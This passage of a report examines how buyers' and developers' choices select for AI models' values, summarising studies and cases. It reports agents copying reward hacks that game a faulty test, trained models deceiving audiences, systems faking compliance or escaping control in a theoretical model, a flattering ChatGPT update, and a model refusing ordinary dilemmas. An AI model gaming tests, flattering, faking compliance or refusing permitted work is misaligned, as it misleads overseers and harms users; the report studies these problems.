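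El and Zou then trained each model on the winning messages and discarded the losing ones, so selection took place within each model's training. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o, a stronger model, checked the messages for several kinds of harmful content. The table shows the percentage of messages it flagged before training and after training by the second method.

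| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouraging harmful behavior | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates went up. In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although silicone wasn't in the product description. The training also worked as a sales method, since real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 56% of 925 comparisons.

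The 189% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts is less alarming than it sounds, because it started from a very low level. Winning and deceiving were also less closely linked than El and Zou's idea of a bargain implies. Llama's social media posts became more popular while their disinformation fell by 29%. Qwen misrepresented products 40% more often after training but gained almost nothing in sales. These figures compare the trained models with the untrained ones, so they do not show how much honesty the models would have lost if El and Zou had trained them on randomly chosen messages. The arithmetic market had such a control, a neutral version in which prompts were picked at random.

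Even so, election disinformation rose by about a quarter in both models. The audience rewarded persuasive messages rather than disinformation itself, but there are more ways to persuade when a message can include invented facts.

### When buyers select on a test

A buyer that cares about values could test for them before renewing a contract. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates what happens over many generations when the test is imperfect. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has one number for how well it scores on the test and another for how much good it does in use. A belief that scores well but does harm counts as deceptive. Models with higher scores leave more descendants, regardless of how much harm they do.

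The outcome depends mostly on ρ, the correlation between a belief's score and its real value. If both numbers follow a bell curve centred on zero, the share of deceptive beliefs before any selection is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

Deceptive beliefs, which are harmful but score well on the test, started at 25% of the population when the test revealed nothing about real value, and at about 10% when the test was good, with a correlation of 0.8. Selection on the useless test raised their share from 25% to about 35%, because it removed beliefs that scored badly, whether they were harmful or helpful. With a perfect test, the deceptive beliefs disappeared. Stronger competition mainly made the population settle sooner and had little effect on its final makeup.

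Eicher also tried several remedies in a more complicated version. Adding questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs made the models slightly worse when used alone. Improving the evaluators' ability to detect harm cut the deceptive share by about four percentage points, but it also lowered the models' test scores, so a company that depends on those scores would have little reason to adopt it. Using both remedies and letting new beliefs appear in each generation cut the deceptive share by about nine points without lowering scores.

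These numbers are abstract, and real models do not store beliefs as separate items. The simulation is most useful as a warning about imperfect tests that organizations already use, such as whether a model agrees with their past decisions.

### Cheating that spreads by example

Bad habits can also spread among copies of one model without any selection, when AI agents read one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty automatic test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade using tricks to pass the tests. An agent could honestly submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that detected the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it.

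When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still copied the idea. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbors and no work was labeled, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

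The agents seem to have treated the system's acceptance of code as permission to cheat. Even with an empty record, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after being told that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. A warning from an honest teammate worked well if it came before the system had accepted a cheat, but when it came afterwards, 82% of agents still cheated.

This copying differs from selection because no variant replaces another. The agents' underlying models stayed the same, and the habit lasted mostly as long as the agent remembered what it had seen. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. An organization can therefore undo much of this change by clearing the shared record,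 whereas it can undo selection only by returning to models or prompts it has abandoned. The two processes could also combine if a developer trains its next model on work that a team of agents got accepted, because the new model could inherit the copied habit. Vaid lists this as an open question.

The model an organization buys also affects how often its agents copy cheats. About four-fifths of Vaid's agents ran one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 copied no cheats, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted. Claude models may not do better than OpenAI's in other settings, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model. Vaid's tasks were also all programming problems with a faulty test. A team of agents reviewing medical claims might learn from one another a phrase that gets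 poorly justified denials past an automatic quality check, but nobody has shown this.

### Whether selection breeds selfish machines

Hendrycks goes much further with the same theory, arguing that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He reasons that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior and may come to dominate the development of AI. He calls an agent selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own kind at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to, as a lion does when it kills another male's cubs.

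Hendrycks argues mainly that scruples limit an agent's options. An agent told never to break the law will sometimes lose to one told not to get caught, because the second can do everything the first can and can also take profitable illegal actions. Companies that use the less scrupulous agent grow, and their rivals copy them. Hendrycks also expects people to check AI less the longer it goes without an obvious mistake, and to give it broader goals because that is more efficient. Developers who build well-behaved agents would not solve the problem, since others could outcompete them with less scrupulous ones.

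In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich deny that AI is evolving in the Darwinian way that produces selfish creatures. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian. Wild animals reproduce on their own, without anyone planning the result, whereas people decide which AI models to copy and choose ones they find useful. Boudry's *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* compares this with dog breeding, in which people have selected for friendliness and obedience, and argues that even fierce competition between AI companies need not produce machines that seek power. Boudry and Friederich do accept that selection can work on software, and Boudry's Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) calls Darwinian selection a proven way of producing selfish creatures in computers as well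 as in nature.

In another exchange in the summer of 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) report in *Reply to Boudry* that Boudry agrees that AI evolving without control is dangerous but thinks they have overstated how close it is. They answer with the precautionary principle, that uncertainty does not justify delaying affordable protection against serious harm. This is a reason to act early, but it does not show that Boudry is wrong about the timing. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to measure when a system has moved from "breeder" conditions, where people control the copying, to an open "ecosystem".

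An insurer choosing between vendors selects models much as a breeder selects animals. Boudry and Friederich are more convincing than Hendrycks about the kind of selection that organizations carry out today, because resisting shutdown does not help a model win contracts. But domestication protects the breeder's interests, and other people's only if the breeder cares about them. A model that never questions an insurer's refusals is perfectly obedient, even when those refusals harm policyholders. Breeders also get traits they did not choose. People who wanted dogs with flat faces ended up with pugs that struggle to breathe, and the insurers in the example ended up with models that miss wrongful denials, although nothing had made those models selfish.

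A more limited version of Hendrycks's point about scruples holds even if AI does not reproduce by itself. It requires only that buyers profit when a model cuts corners and do not pay for the damage.

### Rewarding the models that help

Buyers and the public can deliberately favor careful models, even though they may also favor careless ones by accident. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) work out when this deliberate selection would succeed. In their model, an AI system can use all its resources to copy itself, or it can give up a fraction c of them to provide a service to people. They call the second behavior aligned. People can respond by giving some systems extra resources or by restoring them after a failure.

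General goodwill toward AI does not help. If people support all systems equally, aligned ones bear a cost that the others avoid, and selection removes them even if their services make everyone richer. Support must go to aligned systems in particular. Let s be the probability that people give the reward to an aligned system, and 1 − s the probability that they give it to a self-directed one by mistake. Let B be the size of the reward as a fraction of a system's normal growth. Selection favors full alignment when

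(2s − 1) × B ≥ c

If alignment reduces growth by 10% and people direct their rewards correctly 90% of the time, the reward has to be at least 12.5%. If they direct them correctly only half the time (s = 1/2), no reward is large enough.

In the insurance example, paying every insurer an extra dollar per claim would leave the three models' relative costs unchanged. Suppose instead that one claim in 20 is a wrongful denial and that the insurer pays $50 for each one its model fails to question. This adds $0.25 per claim to the cost of the most careful model, $1.25 to the middle one and $2.25 to the least careful. All three now cost $3.25 per claim, so the market no longer selects against careful review. A larger charge would make it select for careful review. The charge works by making the insurer bear a larger share of the cost of that particular error.

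Aligned behavior can survive even without a regular reward, because copies of one model share the same software and can all fail together, and people may then choose to repair the models that have served them well. This effect is modest. If such failures occur in 2% of generations and alignment reduces growth by 10%, selection favors aligned behavior only 20% of the time, even when people never repair the wrong system and AI cannot repair itself. If people direct their repairs correctly less than about 86% of the time, selection favors no aligned behavior.

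Punishing noncompliance is difficult because a model can gain by only appearing to comply. Lo and Zhao give an example in which real compliance reduces growth by 10%, faking it by 15%, and escaping control by 20%, and evaluators misjudge one system in ten. Compliant systems grow fastest only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a punished system's growth. Below that range, systems grow faster by ignoring the rules and accepting the penalty. Above it, they grow faster by faking compliance, because a system that really complies still risks a large penalty by mistake, while a convincing fake does not.

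Telling good AI systems from bad ones also takes effort. In Lo and Zhao's model, the people who make this effort bear the burden, while everyone benefits from better-behaved AI. Selection therefore works against them unless they keep enough of the benefit for themselves. Firms are similarly tempted to leave the effort to others. An insurer that tests models carefully for wrongful denials pays for the tests, while its rivals can wait for vendors to improve the models.

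Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, and nobody has measured how much alignment disadvantages a commercial model. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) reaches a related conclusion from bargaining theory. When variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, alignment lasts only while someone reliably penalizes the misaligned ones. Mohseni counts losing customers as one such penalty. But the customer for a claims model is the insurer, so patients whose treatment it wrongly refuses cannot impose that penalty by cancelling the contract.

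## What buyers and developers reward in deployed models

Developers reward or penalize a model's values when they train on users' approval and write rules for behavior. Buyers do the same when they set contract terms, compare prices and replace a model that refuses too often. Developers and buyers have documented some of these choices, but nobody has measured how much business a model loses by being careful.

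### The flattering update to ChatGPT

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

In this kind of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, the developer's system scores them, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines signals such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

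In an invented example, someone asks a model about quitting a job to start a hopeless business. An honest answer gets 8 out of 10 for quality and 4 for approval, while a flattering one gets 5 and 9. If approval makes up 20% of the total score and quality the rest, the honest answer scores higher, 7.2 to 5.8. If approval makes up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 6.6 to 6.4. Raising the weight on approval can therefore reward flattery even if nobody decided that flattery is good.

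OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of flattery, but the company had no specific test for it. It released the update because of the users' response, which it later called "the wrong call". User approval had influenced both the training and the decision to release, so the trial with users was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to please them.

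OpenAI changed GPT‑4o's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for flattery and to let behavior problems block a release even when users liked the model. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better measure, but it still measures approval, and someone can be satisfied for years with an adviser who never contradicts them. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. The flattery was obvious enough to notice within days, but a model that agreed with people only slightly too often might have stayed in use.

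### Faithfulness to human intent

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behavior in a document called the Model Spec. In October 2026 it reorganized the document around five values. A model should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, respect people's ability to make their own choices, and care about them. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces these values as a guide for situations that instructions do not cover. OpenAI calls faithfulness "the foundation of this approach", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, the companies that build products on its models give directions within them, and users give directions within both.

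OpenAI's updated Model Spec moves less toward obedience than its new wording suggests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the same absolute prohibitions and a basically unchanged order of authority. But he found that OpenAI had moved a rule about controlling side effects to a level that users can override. It had also removed sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, describing this as retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style.

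The new text also warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", which was the flaw in the 2025 update. The model should point out consequences a person may have overlooked, but it should not treat its guess about what the person would decide on reflection as their decision. For example, it can warn a user that they may regret sending an angry email, then leave the choice to them.

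This approach works well when the person giving the instructions bears the consequences, but in a claims department the patient bears the consequences of the insurer's instructions. A model that told the insurer a refusal looked mistaken and then drafted the letter anyway would arguably be following the rules. The Model Spec also calls for care toward the people affected, so a model might refuse to write the letter, but wrongly refusing to cover a back injection probably doesn't come close to crossing OpenAI's firm boundaries. A model that overruled the insurer, however, would be imposing values that its developer had chosen and that neither the insurer nor the patient had agreed to.

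### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A buyer can also pressure a developer over the limits it sets on its model's use. Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted military use of Claude because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, feared that the military could use it for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon a few hours later, according to Kaitlyn Huamani's Associated Press article *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The timing shows how quickly the Pentagon could find another supplier, though it does not prove that OpenAI accepted terms Anthropic had rejected.

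*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), explains that besides changing suppliers, the government ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and told military contractors that they could not do even unrelated business with it. Suppose a developer earns $100 million a year from the Pentagon and $2 billion from companies that also do military work. Losing the Pentagon's business would cost it $100 million, but a ban of this kind could cost $2.1 billion. Many developers would give up a restriction to avoid the larger loss, even if they were willing to accept the smaller one.

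Anthropic sued the government in March for designating it a supply chain risk, and on August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She found that officials wanted to make "a public example" of the company for criticizing them and had no articulable reason to think it would sabotage its model. Huamani reported that the government was likely to fight the ruling and that a narrower case was still pending in a Washington appeals court.

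The ruling limits how much a government can punish a developer for its restrictions. The Pentagon can still stop buying Claude because of them, but replacing a model can take longer than finding another vendor. Maven reportedly ran Claude during the strikes on Iran, which began around the time of the designation.

The dispute was about what Anthropic would let a customer do with Claude, so it is only indirect evidence about how buyers affect training. But a developer that expects such pressure has a reason to build a model that refuses less.

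### What models will recommend to managers

A company that buys a model for advice also gets the model's priorities, which it may never have compared. Park, whose study of vendor-set limits introduced the idea of stacked delegation, wrote 20 business dilemmas involving safety, honesty, privacy, fairness, autonomy and the welfare of third parties. In each dilemma, one option fitted the values vendors say they train for, such as avoiding harm, and the other favored a business goal. In one, contamination in a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either stop and find the source or keep producing and monitor it.

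Park asked each model for a recommendation 50 times with neutral wording. He then repeated the question, adding a sentence or two about shareholders' returns, a financial crisis or competition. A reversal means a model had favored the vendor's kind of option and switched to the business option in most of its answers.

| Model | Dilemmas where it favored the vendor's kind of option | Reversals under pressure |
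|---|---|---|
| Llama before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

Park also derives how far a prompt would have to move a model before it changed its recommendation. If p is the share of neutral answers that favor the vendor's kind of option, the distance to an even split is

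½ × ln(1 / [4p(1 − p)])

The distance is 0.51 when p is 90% and 1.61 when p is 99%. If a vendor's training allows less movement than that, no prompt will reverse the recommendation. Outsiders cannot measure this limit, so they cannot use the formula to determine in advance whether a prompt will work. But the aligned Llama model behaved roughly as the formula predicts. Pressure reversed its advice in two of the four dilemmas with the shortest distances and in none of the nine with the longest.

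A model that gives the same answer under pressure may be right. The risk of bankruptcy does not make contaminated food safer, so a manager should probably want the same advice about the factory in a crisis. Giving the same answer is a problem when circumstances justify a different one. Park gives the example of an organization that must by law allocate scarce medical care on clinical criteria, but whose model will not recommend doing so because its vendor trained it to avoid discrimination.

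The results by subject are more informative than the totals. GPT and Claude never reversed their advice on physical safety or honesty. On the welfare of third parties, GPT reversed in seven of nine tests and Claude in one. Park suggests that vendors allow the least flexibility where they see the most risk. The evidence is weak because only three dilemmas involved third parties, but it is consistent with a company's incentives, since harm to people outside the company costs it least.

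In a separate test, the two Llama versions ranked shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight decisions, such as how to cut costs. Before alignment training, the model put shareholders first in 69% of its answers and customers first in 8%. Afterwards, it put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. The training changed which groups the model favored, but its rankings were about as far from equal treatment as before.

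Managers may like having such a ranking imposed on them. Park hypothesizes that organizations will tend to delegate the decisions their staff argue about most, because a model that rules out some options ends the argument. This resembles delegating to avoid blame. If he is right, a vendor's priorities will matter most in the decisions a company finds hardest to settle itself.

### Who gets the kidney

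In Park's dilemmas, the advice could be judged against the companies' goals. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a question with no agreed answer, which was who should get the only available kidney when two patients need it. The models received a few facts about each patient, such as their age, how much they drink and how many people depend on them. The researchers compared the models' choices with those people had made in earlier studies.

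People chose between two patients in each of 14 pairs, where the patients differed in age, drinking or dependents. They picked the less popular patient 17% of the time. Eight models, each asked the same questions 60 times, did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time. Part of this gap is unsurprising, because the human figure reflects disagreement among many people, and one person asked 60 times might also be consistent. Dickerson and colleagues respond that the comparison is realistic because an organization would use one model for many cases. If a hospital replaced its doctors' separate judgments with one model, much of their disagreement would disappear from its decisions.

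The models also weighed the facts differently than people did. In 28 comparisons between patients that 289 people had made, people usually gave more weight to age than to drinking, but sometimes preferred an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. DeepSeek's models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. On harder cases from another study, the models gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add, while people gave more weight to how long someone had waited.

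Dickerson and colleagues then offered a third option, flipping a coin. People used it fairly often across all kinds of cases, while the models used it in very few. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it the most, but still much less than people did. Changing the option to "I need more information" or to a statement that both patients deserved the kidney affected a few models somewhat, but indecision remained rare. This is more direct evidence about hesitation than the models' consistency is, because both people and models could decline to choose.

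Further training helped only partly. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 30 decisions by each of 132 people and tested them on ten more by each person. When a coin flip was allowed, the best model's accuracy rose from 45% to 66%, which made it about as accurate as a simple statistical model trained on the same decisions. The language models now flipped coins, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

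These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be less decisive. The pairs also leave out medical compatibility and everything else a transplant service considers. The study does not explain why the models were so decisive, so we shouldn't assume that customers demanded it, although indecision has disadvantages for a buyer.

Suppose one model decides every insurance claim for $1 per claim, while another costs the same but refers the hardest 10% to staff, at $30 per referral. The second model then costs an average of $4 per claim. If the first model would get one in ten of the hard claims wrong, with each error causing $2,000 of harm, referral prevents an average of $20 of harm per claim. An insurer that bears 10% of the harm saves only $2 of that, less than the extra $3 it spends on referrals, so it will prefer the first model. It would need to bear more than 15% of the harm for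 the second model to save it money.

Researchers can also have an incentive to choose models that answer. Park had planned to include Google's Gemini, but it refused to answer many of the dilemmas, so he limited his main analysis of commercial models to GPT and Claude, which gave him usable answers. That was sensible for his study, and a company that needs a recommendation quickly might make the same choice.

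### When caution sells

Developers also have commercial reasons to make models cautious. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals, alongside preventing serious harm to others. Park expects liability, regulation and concern for reputation to lead vendors to tighten their control as models make more important decisions. Some customers want caution too. California allows only a qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary, so an insurer there gains less from a model that will refuse claims on its own.

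Caution benefits a vendor most when people can see the harm and trace it to the model. If a chatbot encourages a suicide or helps someone build a weapon, the developer may face lawsuits and bad press. But if a claims model fails to question a refusal, the patient may never learn that the insurer used a model. Buyers are therefore more likely to reward compliance in ordinary decisions about outsiders, especially if they earn money from a particular answer, as Medicare's review companies do from refusals. Speed and price also favor compliance when careful work takes longer, as they did in the simulated market that charged agents for every token.

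These incentives could produce models that are very strict about dramatic harms and lenient about small ones. GPT's answers in Park's study fit that description, but Claude's mostly do not, so vendors still have a choice. Buyers could use these differences to get better models. Park recommends that they test a model's recommendations in each area before buying it and again whenever the vendor updates it. Such tests would help a responsible hospital find a model whose answers protect patients' interests, but they would be just as useful to an insurer looking for a model whose answers do not.

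### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that choices like these could eventually cause people to lose control over their institutions. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. Voting and consumer choice also constrain institutions, but people have more leverage when they can stop working or refuse an order. If AI can do the same work more cheaply, each institution has a reason to replace people, and those that don't may lose to rivals that do.

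As institutions come to need people less, they have less reason to serve them. The effects can reinforce one another, because companies that earn money with few workers can use it to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the trend harder to reverse. People as a whole could lose the ability to change course even if every AI system did what its operator asked. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent and catastrophic.

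Critics reply that people who no longer work can still vote and own property. If AI systems do what people ask, citizens could use them to notice the drift and organize against it. Defenders of the argument therefore have to explain why people with such capable help would fail to protect themselves. They answer that each person or company may see the danger but lose too much by acting alone, as in an arms race. Critics also point out that institutions already look after many people whose work they do not need. Pensioners do well in many countries, and Norway remained a democracy after it became rich from oil. But pensioners have votes and working relatives, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil, so neither example shows what would happen if institutions needed hardly anyone.

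The cases in this report support the first steps of the argument better than its conclusion. Organizations have often automated decisions about people they could safely ignore, such as welfare claimants and prisoners. OpenAI, which needed its users, withdrew the flattering update within days, while Australia's government kept raising false welfare debts under Robodebt for about four years. Dependence doesn't explain all of that difference, because restoring an old model is much easier than abandoning a program that a budget relies on. Robodebt also ran on simple software, at a time when the government needed workers and voters as much as ever. It is evidence that institutions neglect people with little power, as they did long before AI, but not that AI is making everyone powerless. Courts staffed by people also stopped several of these systems.

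The Pentagon dispute is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. A government that wants to watch or attack its own citizens has usually needed help from many people, some of whom may refuse. Surveillance and weapons that need fewer people would weaken that protection, especially if their software is as compliant as the language models in the cheating experiments by Köbis and colleagues. In 2026 Anthropic refused, and a court protected it from retaliation. But the Pentagon had a deal with another AI company within hours, while soldiers would be hard to replace all at once.
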